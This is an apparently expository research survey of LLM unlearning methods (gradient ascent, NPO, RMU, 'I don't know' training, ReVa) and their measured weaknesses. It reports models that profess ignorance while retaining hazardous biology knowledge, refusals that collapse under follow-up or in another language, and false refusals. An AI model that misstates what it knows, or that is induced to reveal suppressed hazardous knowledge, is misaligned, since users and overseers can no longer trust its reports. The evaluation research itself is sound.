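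The large gains on DirectRefusal and R1-ACT may come partly from breaking up repetition, as well as from familiar phrasing. DirectRefusal uses a fixed, short pattern of reasoning, and R1-ACT follows a set three-step structure, so rephrasing them makes the text more varied and probably longer. STAR-1 contains reasoning about safety policies with no such formula, and rephrasing it gained only 3.4 points.

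A model sometimes learns to judge requests better from another model's text than from its own. In Si and colleagues' experiments, training on reflections written by GPT-4 reduced false refusals more than training on the model's own reflections. A small base model's reflections may be easy for it to learn but contain poor reasoning about the request.

### From refusals to safe completions

Developers have also moved away from teaching a choice between complying and refusing. Si and colleagues cite 2024 work by Guan and colleagues at OpenAI that put written safety rules into training and reduced both jailbreaks and false refusals. In August 2025, alongside GPT-5, OpenAI described a further step in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, which bases training on whether the model's answer is safe instead of whether the request looks dangerous. During reinforcement learning, an answer that breaks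 the safety policy loses reward, with larger penalties for more serious violations. Safe answers earn more reward the more helpful they are. A helpful answer can be complete, give general information without dangerous details, or refuse with reasons and suggest a safe alternative.

Safe-completion training suits requests that could serve a harmless or a harmful purpose, such as asking how much energy it takes to ignite fireworks. The model can explain the general principle and leave out the details that would help someone cause harm. If a model can only comply or refuse, its response depends on how it classifies the user's intention, which the request may not make clear.

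This reward doesn't require any particular wording, and a bare stock refusal scores low on helpfulness, so the reward should discourage the repetition that caused problems in Kim and Kim's experiments. But it also changes how much information the model may give, so a fall in false refusals could come from the more permissive policy as well as from the wording.

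## Gradient ascent and negative preference optimization: training without a target text

Developers can also train a model not to produce a text without choosing a replacement for it. In the running example, they would make "1948" an unlikely answer to the question about the WHO and leave open what the model writes instead. The simplest method is gradient ascent. It takes the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the forget set and changes the weights to raise it, which is the same as minimising

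$$L_{\text{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_F}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to text *y* after prompt *x*. If lowering the loss taught the model this text, raising it should roughly undo the lesson.

### Why gradient ascent has no stopping point

Training on a refusal slows down as it succeeds, because the push on each target token is one minus the token's probability. Gradient ascent reverses the direction of that push but keeps its size, so it pushes hardest on text that the model has already stopped producing. When the model gives "1948" a probability of 0.9, the downward push is 0.1. When the probability is one in a million, the push is 0.999999.

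The loss has no minimum either, since the logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. Cutting the probability of "1948" from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers the loss by 2.3, and so does cutting it from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷, a change no user would notice. Gu and colleagues point out that a model can lower this loss by reducing the token's own score or by raising the scores of other tokens. Making one irrelevant word overwhelmingly likely therefore lowers the loss as effectively as any other solution.

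Researchers usually test unlearning on TOFU, in which a model first learns 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors and then has to forget some of those authors. When Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) applied gradient ascent to Llama-2-7B-Chat in *Negative Preference Optimization*, the model's general ability quickly fell to zero and it began to write gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse. Stopping early can prevent this, but the best stopping point varied between tasks with no clear pattern, and it came after only six training steps when the model had to forget 1% of the authors.

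A collapsed model can get the same scores as one that has unlearned successfully. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked a small Llama model that had undergone gradient ascent about the professions of an invented author's parents, and it repeated the word "always" over and over. All three standard scores for remaining knowledge were close to zero, as they should be after perfect unlearning.

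The damage spreads because the model uses the same weights for other text. In *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) estimated this damage from the dot product of the gradients of the unlearning objective and the ordinary loss on data the model should keep. For gradient ascent on Llama-2-7B, the estimated harm to performance on that data was about as large as the effect on the forget set, and it was greatest in the bottom third of the network.

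Adding a retain loss to gradient ascent, a combination known as gradient difference, protects some of the model's ability. On the 5% version of TOFU, *Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a general utility score of 0.62 before unlearning, 0.00 after gradient ascent alone and 0.56 after gradient difference. Even with the retain loss, the model was easy to tell apart from one that had never learned about TOFU's fictional authors.

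### From direct preference optimization to NPO

Negative preference optimization (NPO) is derived from direct preference optimization (DPO). Like gradient ascent, it lowers the probability of a text, but its updates shrink as that probability falls.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO as a way to learn from preferences without reinforcement learning, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the derivation. It assumes that every response has a reward *R*(*x*, *y*), and that people prefer response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_l))$, where σ is the logistic function. Suppose a model should earn as much reward as possible but pays a penalty for drifting from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best possible model is then

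$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here β sets the strength of the penalty, and *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$R(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Nobody can compute *Z*(*x*), because it is a sum over every possible response. But it is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. DPO can therefore train the model directly, with the loss

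$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The factor 1/β only rescales the loss. A forget set has texts to reject but none to prefer, so Zhang, Lin and colleagues treat each forget-set text as $y_l$ and delete the term for $y_w$:

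$$L_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_F}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The reference model is now the model before unlearning. Deleting the term is equivalent to assuming a preferred response whose probability never changes. It also weakens the theoretical justification, because *Z*(*x*) cancels only when two responses are compared. NPO is best understood as a loss modelled on DPO, and the argument for using it depends on how well it works.

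### How the push weakens

Let *r* be the current probability of a text divided by its original probability. Differentiating the NPO loss gives

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{NPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_F}\left[\frac{2r^\beta}{1+r^\beta}\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

This is the gradient of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight, which starts at 1 and falls towards 0. With β = 0.1, the two methods compare as follows:

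| *r* | Gradient ascent: change in loss | Gradient ascent: weight | NPO: loss | NPO: weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 13.86 | 1 |
| 0.01 | −4.61 | 1 | 9.78 | 0.77 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | −23.03 | 1 | 1.91 | 0.18 |
| 10⁻³⁰ | −69.08 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.002 |

Because *r* describes a whole text, each token in a 20-token answer only has to fall to about a third of its original probability for *r* to reach 10⁻¹⁰. A larger β reduces the weight sooner. With β = 1, the weight is already down to 0.02 at *r* = 0.01. As β approaches zero, the weight approaches 1 and NPO turns into gradient ascent.

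The NPO loss can't fall below zero, and it reaches zero only if the model gives the text zero probability. NPO therefore slows down but never stops completely. Zhang, Lin and colleagues proved this for logistic regression, a simple classifier. The distance the weights travel grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, and to the logarithm of that number under NPO. Increasing the steps from 100 to 10,000 would multiply the distance by 100 under gradient ascent and, ignoring constants, by about two under NPO.

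### The original experiments

Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested NPO on TOFU in 2024, again with Llama-2-7B-Chat. They scored each model's general utility and its forget quality, which is the *p*-value of a statistical test for differences between the unlearned model and one retrained without the forgotten authors. They counted a value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting.

When the model had to forget 5% of the authors, only versions of NPO passed this threshold. At 10%, where earlier methods had struggled, only NPO with a retain loss passed it and preserved most of the model's utility. NPO also passed at 50% when the researchers gave the retain loss 5 times the weight of the NPO loss, and at 90% when they gave it 12 times the weight.

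Increasing the weight of the retain loss also improved forgetting, up to about twice the weight of the NPO loss. Zhang, Lin and colleagues suggest that the retain loss preserves the form of an answer while NPO changes the facts. The resulting model wrote fluent sentences about the forgotten authors but got the details wrong. This is the right result by TOFU's standard, since a model that was never trained on facts about an author will also make something up. Unlike a refusal, such an answer could lead users to take invented details for facts.

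These results are weaker evidence about dangerous knowledge than the 90% figure might suggest. The model had learned about the invented authors in a short round of fine-tuning, with 20 questions for each, whereas facts from pretraining can appear in thousands of documents. Also, a *p*-value above 0.05 means only that the test found no difference on one kind of measurement.

### SimNPO and weighted gradient ascent

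Fan and colleagues found two weaknesses in NPO, both caused by its comparison with the original model. NPO pushes the probability of every text far below its original value, even if that value was already low. Because *r* starts at 1 for every text, NPO also begins as plain gradient ascent and does much of its damage to the model's utility in the first few passes over the data.

Their alternative, SimNPO, drops the reference model and uses the text's typical probability per token, $\bar p = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{1/|y|}$, where |*y*| is the number of tokens. With its optional margin set to zero, the loss and the resulting weight are

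$$L_{\text{SimNPO}}(\theta) = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(-\beta\log\bar p)\big], \qquad \text{weight} = \frac{1}{|y|}\cdot\frac{2\bar p^{\,\beta}}{1+\bar p^{\,\beta}}$$

With β = 2, a text with a typical token probability of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.90 before the division by length, and one with a typical token probability of 0.1 gets 0.02. SimNPO therefore does little to lower the probability of text that is already unlikely. On the 5% version of TOFU, it reached a forget quality of 0.99, compared with 0.79 for NPO, at nearly the same utility (0.58 and 0.57).

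Later papers are less favourable to SimNPO but disagree about what goes wrong. *Unlearning That Lasts* reports that SimNPO often strays far from the original model and loses much of its utility, even with a retain loss. In Li and colleagues' tests on TOFU with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, SimNPO kept almost all of its utility but forgot far less than NPO. The balance between forgetting and keeping utility seems to depend heavily on the settings.

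Weighted gradient ascent scales the update for each token instead of each text. Wang, Zhou and colleagues start from the identity $\nabla\log p = \frac{1}{p}\nabla p$ and attribute the collapse to the factor 1/*p*, which grows as a token becomes less likely. Because ∇*p* shrinks along with *p*, the update stays finite, but the factor cancels the shrinkage that would otherwise weaken updates on text the model has already forgotten. They therefore multiply each token's term by $p^\alpha$. With α = 5, a token with a probability of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.59, and one with a probability of 0.5 gets only 0.03.

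They compared the methods on the 10% version of TOFU with Llama-2-7B, adding a penalty for drift on the retain set in every case. Extraction strength measures how firmly a model holds a text, so it should stay high for the retain set and fall for the forget set:

| Method | Extraction strength, retain set | Extraction strength, forget set |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 |
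| NPO | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Weighted gradient ascent | 0.66 | 0.03 |

Weighted gradient ascent was clearly better than NPO here. But Li and colleagues, who used a newer Llama model and a different combination of scores, found that NPO made the model forget more than weighted gradient ascent did, at the same utility. *Exploring Criteria of Loss Reweighting to Enhance LLM Unlearning* (2025) treats both methods as gradient ascent with different weights, and the weights don't specify what the model should write instead.

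### Where the freed probability goes

When an unlearning method makes the unwanted text less likely, other text becomes more likely. With softmax, more of the freed probability goes to text that was already likely, because a step of gradient ascent lowers the score of the unwanted token and raises the score of every other token in proportion to that token's current probability.

Suppose a model is completing the sentence "The WHO was founded in" and can choose between four tokens. The table shows what happens when gradient ascent acts directly on the scores, with a step size of 1:

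| Next token | Start | After 1 step | After 3 steps | After 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1948 | 70% | 60% | 24% | 2% |
| April | 20% | 28% | 60% | 91% |
| 1946 | 8% | 10% | 13% | 6% |
| 1950 | 2% | 2% | 3% | 1% |

Almost all the probability moves to "April", which is naturally followed by "1948". The model no longer writes the sentence in the forget set, but it still gives the date. In a real network, all these scores depend on shared weights, so the result is less tidy.

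Li and colleagues call this the squeezing effect and found it in practice. After NPO, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model's answer about an invented author changed from "typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience" to "She mainly writes in English." The probability of the original answer fell from 0.98 to 0.06 and the overlap in wording from 1.00 to 0.20, so the automatic scores indicated substantial forgetting.

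To check that this was more than an unlucky example, they sampled many answers from the original model and sorted them by probability. A language model judged the most probable answers to be the closest in meaning to the text that was supposed to be forgotten. Early in training, gradient ascent and NPO both made these close paraphrases *more* likely. Gradient ascent later made them unlikely, along with everything else, but under NPO they stayed likely.

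Their remedy is to lower the probability of the model's most likely alternatives along with that of the original text. One version does this for likely tokens, and the other samples whole answers from the model and adds them to the forget set. Sampling whole answers gave the best balance of forgetting and utility in most of their tests, but the gains over NPO on TOFU were often small. It also rules out more replies without specifying which one the model should give.

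### A destination that nobody chose

NPO might have no consistent direction, since its loss never mentions a desired reply. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, found evidence that it does have one. They trained Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on the 5% version of TOFU and recorded what the finished models wrote in reply to new prompts. They then went back to checkpoints saved every 10 steps during training and calculated whether the next NPO update would make those final replies more likely:

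$$\delta = \nabla_\theta L_{\text{end}}(\theta)^\top\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{NPO}}(\theta)$$

$L_{\text{end}}$ is the ordinary loss on the final replies, and a positive δ means that the update moves the model towards them. The scores were positive at every checkpoint for both models.

This result isn't trivial, even though the researchers chose the replies after seeing where training ended, because the same test can come out differently. In DPO, where the model also learns from preferred responses, the part of the loss that makes rejected responses less likely produced no clear movement towards the final replies on prompts like those in training. Most of that movement came from the preferred responses. Without them, the model's existing tendencies seem to supply a stable target, which fits Li and colleagues' account. The test doesn't measure whether the final replies are any good, and a model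 could move just as steadily towards a paraphrase of the secret or towards nonsense.

*Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests unlearning methods on the biology questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone build dangerous weapons. After NPO, the model answered a question in English with meaningless symbols but revealed the knowledge when asked the same question in Spanish. Gradient difference instead removed too much, including knowledge that the model was meant to keep.

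The researchers picked these individual cases to illustrate the problem, but they report similar failures on other datasets. They attribute the failures to the lack of a target, because a list of forbidden texts doesn't define where the topic ends or how the model should respond to questions about it. Their method adds target texts in which the model reasons about whether a question belongs to the topic and then declines. It also keeps a term based on gradient ascent to suppress the knowledge itself. *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (2025) pursues the same goal more simply, by mixing gradient ascent with training on safe answers.

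Developers can also specify what a reply must avoid and leave the wording to the model. *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zaradoukas, Prenkaj and Kasneci, 2026) samples several answers to each question and rewards those that contain none of about 50 terms linked to the forbidden topic. The model kept 98% of its utility, but the method's unlearning effectiveness on the paper's benchmark was only 11%. Matching terms also misses answers that describe the topic without using any listed term.

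### A target for the activations

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Nathaniel Li and colleagues introduced in 2024 together with WMDP, does have a target, but the target is a pattern of internal activity. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) contrasts it with NPO, which works on the model's output probabilities. RMU picks one layer of the network and trains the model so that text from the forget set produces a fixed, random activation there. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) gives the objective as

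$$L_{\text{RMU}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_F}\left[\frac{1}{L_x}\sum_{t\in x}\big\|M_\theta(t) - c\,u\big\|_2^2\right] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_R}\left[\frac{1}{L_x}\sum_{t\in x}\big\|M_\theta(t) - M_{\text{ref}}(t)\big\|_2^2\right]$$

$M_\theta(t)$ is the activation at token *t*, $M_{\text{ref}}(t)$ is the original model's activation there, and $L_x$ is the number of tokens. The vector *u* is a random unit vector, *c* sets the length of the target activation, and α sets the weight on keeping activations close to the original model's.

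If an activation has only two numbers, (3, 1), and the target *cu* is (6, 8), the squared distance between them is 9 + 49 = 58. After training moves the activation to (5.9, 7.9), the squared distance is 0.02 and the gradient has almost vanished. RMU therefore has a natural stopping point, unlike gradient ascent. However, the target doesn't determine what the remaining layers produce from the scrambled activation.

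On WMDP, this preserves the model's other abilities fairly well. Li, Wang and colleagues started from Zephyr-7B, which answered 64% of the biology questions correctly and scored 58% on the general knowledge test MMLU. RMU reduced the biology score to 29%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and left MMLU at 55%. NPO reduced the biology score to 27%, but it also reduced MMLU to 44%. With either method, the knowledge may still be in the weights despite the low biology score.

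RMU is sensitive to its settings. Wang, Zhou and colleagues found that a middle layer worked better than an early or late one, and that a badly chosen *c* could produce the opposite of unlearning. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes an adaptive version that sets the target's length based on the length of the original activations. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) adds that RMU takes a lot of computation, and that it is hard to tell from the weights what it has changed.

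RMU can also resemble a refusal triggered by alarming words. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* reports that RMU reacts strongly to keywords and, once a hazardous concept appears, distorts the activations for every later token in the prompt. This looks more like blocking access to the knowledge than removing it.

### Damage to existing refusals

Developers may want a model to unlearn something after it has had safety training. Sweeney (2026), in *Revocable Learned State via Process Sidecars*, tested how this affects the model's refusals. He taught small models 64 secret codes, trained them to refuse requests connected with the codes, and then applied unlearning to the codes.

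To score refusals, Sweeney used the margin *m*, which is the log-probability of refusing minus the log-probability of complying. He compared the unlearned model with the model just before unlearning and with an ideal model that had the same safety training but never learned the codes:

$$\text{refusal closure} = \frac{m_{\text{unlearned}} - m_{\text{before}}}{m_{\text{ideal}} - m_{\text{before}}}$$

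A score of 1 matches the ideal model, 0 means no change, and a negative score means that refusals have become weaker. The results were:

| Method | Model | Runs | Refusal closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 6 settings | −15 to −33 |
| Gradient ascent | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 6 settings | −33 to −55 |
| Gradient ascent | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 5 | −43.4 (mean) |
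| Gradient ascent | Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 1 | −38.7 |
| NPO | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 5 | −1.33 (mean) |

Suppose the margin was 10 before unlearning and 11 in the ideal model. A closure of −43 would put it at −33, and the model would strongly favour complying. If the two margins had been 100 and 101, the same closure would put it at 57, and the model would still refuse. The scores therefore show that gradient ascent weakened refusals far more than NPO did, but they don't measure how many requests the models went on to answer. The largest model also had only one run.

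Gradient ascent did this damage even though the loss in the main 1.5-billion-parameter runs included a term for preserving safety. Sweeney's explanation is that safety training leaves a model near the bottom of a valley in the safety loss $L_S$. For a step of size α in direction *d*,

$$L_S(\theta + \alpha d) - L_S(\theta) \approx \alpha\,\nabla L_S^\top d + \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,d^\top\nabla^2 L_S\,d$$

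Near a minimum of the loss, the gradient is close to zero, so the first-order term nearly vanishes. The second-order term grows with the square of the step length and is positive wherever the loss curves upwards. Small steps therefore do little harm, but a step ten times as long does a hundred times as much. A method that keeps pushing at full strength is likely to raise the loss, and a method whose push fades is less likely to. We can predict the direction of the damage from this, but not its size.

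RMU left the refusals almost unchanged in the same experiments, but the secret codes were still easy to pick out from decoys, so the model had hardly unlearned anything. Sweeney tried only a limited range of settings for RMU, and a stronger version might have removed more of the codes but damaged the refusals more.

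## Training a model to say "I don't know"

Gradient ascent and NPO don't specify what a model should write in place of a forgotten answer, and it often writes nonsense or invented facts. "I don't know" training supplies a target text, as safety training does. Developers pair each question in the forget set with a reply such as "I don't know" and fine-tune the model on the pairs. Someone who asks when the WHO was founded then gets a polite reply that the model doesn't know. The drawback is that the model gives the same reply whether it has lost the date or still stores it.

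### Where the replies came from

*TOFU* supplied the standard list of 100 "I don't know" replies. Its training method replaces each answer in the forget set with a random reply from the list and gives the retain loss equal weight. *TOFU* calls this "preference optimization", although the loss is cross-entropy and never compares two replies. Other papers call it rejection tuning or IDK tuning. *TOFU* also tried DPO but found it unstable. A few of the 100 replies, such as "I'm not sure I can help with that", could be mistaken for safety refusals.

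A model trained to say "I don't know" has a clear advantage over one that only lacks the knowledge, because the latter may make up an answer. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, questioned a model that had never trained on the fictional authors in TOFU's forget set. GPT-4o judged 74% of its answers to be hallucinations. A person who had asked a company to remove their data might well object to a model that invents facts about them.

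To find out whether knowledge survives behind a reply, TOFU looks at the probabilities of answers that the model doesn't give. Its truth ratio is

$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} P(\hat a_i \mid q)^{1/|\hat a_i|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

where $\tilde a$ is a paraphrase of the right answer to question *q*, and the $\hat a_i$ are *n* wrong answers in the same form. One invented author, Carmen Montenegro, writes historical fiction. Suppose a model gives that answer a typical probability per token of 0.6 and gives wrong genres 0.2, for a ratio of 0.33. If "I don't know" training cuts these to 0.3 and 0.1, the ratio is still 0.33, so the model still favours the truth. In the benchmark's own tests on Llama-2-7B, neither this training nor any of the three other methods reached a *p*-value above 0.01 on the smallest forget set. A statistical test could still easily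 tell the models from one that had never seen the authors.

### When ignorance spreads

A model trained to say "I don't know" about some authors tends to say it about others too. Yuan and colleagues found on TOFU that the overlap between the model's replies and the correct answers fell almost as fast on the retain set as on the forget set, while the probability of the original answers barely changed.

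The opening words probably explain these two seemingly contradictory results. The researchers measured the average probability of an answer's tokens. If a 20-token answer has a probability of 0.95 at every token, and training cuts only the first to 0.3, the average falls from 0.95 to 0.92. But the model will still start with "I'm not sure" most of the time, and when it does, it won't reach the other 19 tokens.

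An ordinary retain loss raises the probability of the right answer without singling out the reply that is displacing it. Yuan and colleagues therefore added a term that compares the two, called answer preservation (AP):

$$L_{\text{AP}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(-\beta\log\frac{P_\theta(y' \mid x)}{P_\theta(y \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here *x* is a question from the retain set, *y* is its right answer and *y′* is a random "I don't know" reply. The gradient pushes *y* up and *y′* down, with a weight of

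$$W = \frac{1}{1 + \big(P_\theta(y \mid x)/P_\theta(y' \mid x)\big)^{\beta}}$$

With β = 0.1, the weight is 0.01 when the right answer is 10²⁰ times as probable as "I don't know", 0.5 when the two are equally probable, and 0.91 when "I don't know" is 10¹⁰ times as probable as the right answer. The term therefore has little effect until "I don't know" starts to displace right answers. "I don't know" training combined with this term is called IDK+AP.

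Yuan and colleagues tested it on facts about 20 real people that Llama-3-8B-Instruct had learned in pretraining. They compared it with cross-entropy training and DPO, both with an ordinary retain loss. DPO used "I don't know" as the preferred reply and the true answer as the rejected one.

| Method | Utility on other people | Forgetting | TriviaQA, general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.61 | 0.30 | 51% |
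| "I don't know" training | 0.00 | 0.82 | 25% |
| DPO | 0.00 | 0.86 | 9% |
| IDK+AP | 0.53 | 0.82 | 34% |

The utility score is a harmonic mean of several measures, so a single measure near zero pulls the whole score close to zero. Even so, models trained with the two methods without AP treated the other people much like the ones they were supposed to forget. IDK+AP largely solved this problem, although the model's TriviaQA score still fell by a third. IDK+AP also needs enough retained data. When the researchers made the model forget 90% of TOFU's authors over nine rounds, its utility fell almost to zero. Adding general instructions to the shrinking retain set largely prevented this.

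The forgetting score is a weaker measure of lost knowledge than its name suggests. It is one minus the average of five measures, three of which assess only the text the model writes. A model that always answered "I don't know" and scored zero on those three could average 0.44 on the two probability measures and still get a forgetting score of 0.82.

### Professed ignorance and multiple-choice answers

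In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu and colleagues tested whether a model that says "I don't know" still has the knowledge it was trained to forget. They require an unlearned model to lose the target knowledge and to admit consistently that it lacks it. A model fails if it reconstructs the forgotten facts, invents substitutes, or says it doesn't know and then drops that claim when asked again.

They trained Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B to unlearn the WMDP biology material and tested them on it with both open and multiple-choice questions. After IDK+AP, Llama-3-8B answered 70.70% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 71.09% before, but it declined 15.01% of the open questions, up from 5.92%. On Zephyr, IDK+AP produced far more refusals, and multiple-choice accuracy again stayed high. The training made the models decline more open questions, but they could still use the knowledge to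 answer multiple-choice ones.

This is clearly a failure of unlearning, but the case for calling the model dishonest is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The target texts for IDK+AP were ten sentences such as "I cannot provide information about biological weapons or bioterrorism." That is a safety refusal, and a model that declines to share something it knows isn't lying.

### How long a profession of ignorance holds

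Gu and colleagues also asked whether a refusal survives a follow-up. The rejection rate (RR) is the share of open questions that a model declines at first. For each of those, the researchers then asked "Are you really sure you don't know the answer to this question?" and told the model to answer only yes or no. A "yes" or another refusal counts as consistent. The share of refusals that pass is the multi-turn rejection consistency (QAMRC), and

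$$\text{RR2R} = \text{RR} \times \text{QAMRC}$$

is the share of all questions that the model declines in both rounds.

To study stability separately from surviving knowledge, they first applied RMU, which scrambles a model's activations on the forget set, and then trained the model to decline. This model declined 63.41% of the questions at first and 26.17% in both rounds, so about 41% of its initial refusals held.

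The results on Zephyr were:

| Model | Declined at first | Declined in both rounds | Refusals that held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.85% | 1.53% | 83% |
| RMU | 1.36% | 0.19% | 14% |
| RMU, then "I don't know" training | 63.41% | 26.17% | 41% |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.86% | 45.42% | 75% |

Whether a model keeps saying "I don't know" after a follow-up is poor evidence of whether it still has the knowledge, so the two questions need separate answers. The model trained with RMU and then "I don't know" training dropped most of its refusals, even though RMU had already brought its multiple-choice accuracy close to guessing and left it little to reveal. Zephyr trained with IDK+AP kept its knowledge, yet a relatively large share of its refusals survived the follow-up.

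The yes-or-no format limits what the follow-up can show. A model that answers "no" has withdrawn its claim of ignorance, but this doesn't show that it can give the answer. A model that tends to answer "yes" to any question would look consistent. Gu and colleagues also did not test relearning, so the low accuracy after RMU doesn't establish that the knowledge has been removed from the weights.

### Training the activations to match a refusal

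ReVa, short for refusal-vector alignment, is Gu and colleagues' own method. It uses RMU's loss but replaces the random target direction with a meaningful one. To find this direction, the researchers gave the RMU model 20 unanswerable questions, such as how many neurons a particular named person has, and instructed it to admit ignorance. They averaged its activations just before each reply. Training then moved the activations for forget-set text towards that average. It used no target text and took about 6 minutes, compared with 211 for IDK+AP.

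About 75% of the resulting refusals held, compared with 41% after training on sentences. ReVa also did less damage to the model's general knowledge. The model answered 1,592 questions correctly, compared with 1,591 for the original and 1,512 after RMU and "I don't know" training.

In a longer test with paraphrased follow-ups, the share of questions that the ReVa model declined to answer fell from 63.98% in the first round to 51.52%, 41.20%, 31.78% and then 25.49%. Refusals fell by roughly a fifth each time, so a user who kept asking could still often get some answer. The model also mostly guessed on multiple-choice questions that included "I don't know" as a fifth option, choosing that option at most 7.18% of the time.

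ReVa works only on a model that has already gone through RMU or something similar. Applying it to the same layer of the original Zephyr barely changed accuracy (64.70% before, 64.73% after) and made the model refuse only 2.43% of questions. Gu and colleagues call this superficial refusal, but the model hardly refused at all. Perhaps ReVa can redirect activations that RMU has disrupted, but can't stop a model from answering when its path from question to answer still works.

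### An "I don't know" option with the words removed

Models trained with gradient ascent or NPO seemed to do much better on the fifth option. On Llama-3-8B, the NPO model chose "I don't know" for 71.01% of the questions. This may not have been an admission that it had forgotten the material, because the model chose the last option about as often (71.12%) when Gu and colleagues changed its text to "I like the weather in California." The original Llama chose "I don't know" for 12.14% of the questions and the remark about the weather for 2.36%.

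This behaviour can be mechanical. One variant of NPO chose the last option 57.14% of the time with either text. That matches four sevenths, and the researchers list seven versions of the prompt format, so the model almost certainly picked the last option for every question in four formats and never in the other three.

As a further control, they shuffled the fifth option among all five positions. A model that always picks the same position would then choose that option 20% of the time, regardless of its content. After NPO, the model chose "I don't know" 19.24% of the time and the irrelevant sentence 17.65% of the time. After gradient ascent with a retain loss, the figures were 19.71% and 17.88%. The original model chose them 9.87% and 3.69% of the time, so its choices still depended on meaning.

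These unlearned models had avoided the options that used to contain right answers, which left only the last position. Their first-token predictions were also extremely concentrated, often on rare or irrelevant tokens. On Zephyr, NPO cut correct general-knowledge answers from 1,591 to 53 and the rate of following instructions from 99% to zero. Answers from a model in that state can't show what knowledge it has, whatever the format.

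### False answers as targets

Developers can also train a model to give a specific wrong answer, for example that the WHO dates from 1962. Such counterfactual targets avoid both gibberish and endless professions of ignorance. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning*, compared them with the alternatives on RWKU, a benchmark about 200 real public figures. They define

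$$\text{retain cost} = \frac{\text{fall in accuracy on the retain set}}{\text{fall in accuracy on the forget set}}$$

and also measure how often a model avoids hallucination on HaluEval, a separate benchmark:

| Method | Retain cost, Llama-3-8B | Retain cost, Mistral-7B | HaluEval, Llama | HaluEval, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | – | – | 71% | 82% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.28 | 0.45 | 66% | 77% |
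| NPO | 0.33 | 0.51 | 66% | 80% |
| Refusals, cross-entropy | 0.44 | 0.50 | 85% | 76% |
| Refusals, DPO | 0.54 | 0.58 | 92% | 72% |
| False passages, cross-entropy | 1.30 | 1.60 | 38% | 71% |
| False answers, DPO | 0.92 | 0.91 | 45% | 34% |
| False answers, AltPO | 0.61 | 0.71 | 45% | 57% |

AltPO is another preference method that trains on alternative answers. Its ratio of accuracy lost on the retain set to accuracy lost on the forget set is only slightly higher than that of refusals with DPO, and on Llama it produced the most forgetting of any method. The ratio is also lower for methods that forget more, given the same damage elsewhere. Training Mistral on false passages lowered accuracy on the forget set by only 15 points, so any damage elsewhere has a large effect on the ratio.

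The effect on hallucination is harder to dismiss, because all three methods with false targets made both models less truthful about unrelated subjects, usually by a wide margin. Training a model to state falsehoods about celebrities seems to make it more likely to state falsehoods in general. Training on refusals appeared to improve Llama's score on HaluEval, but Ye and colleagues suspect that the benchmark rewards excessive refusing, and refusals made Mistral's score worse.

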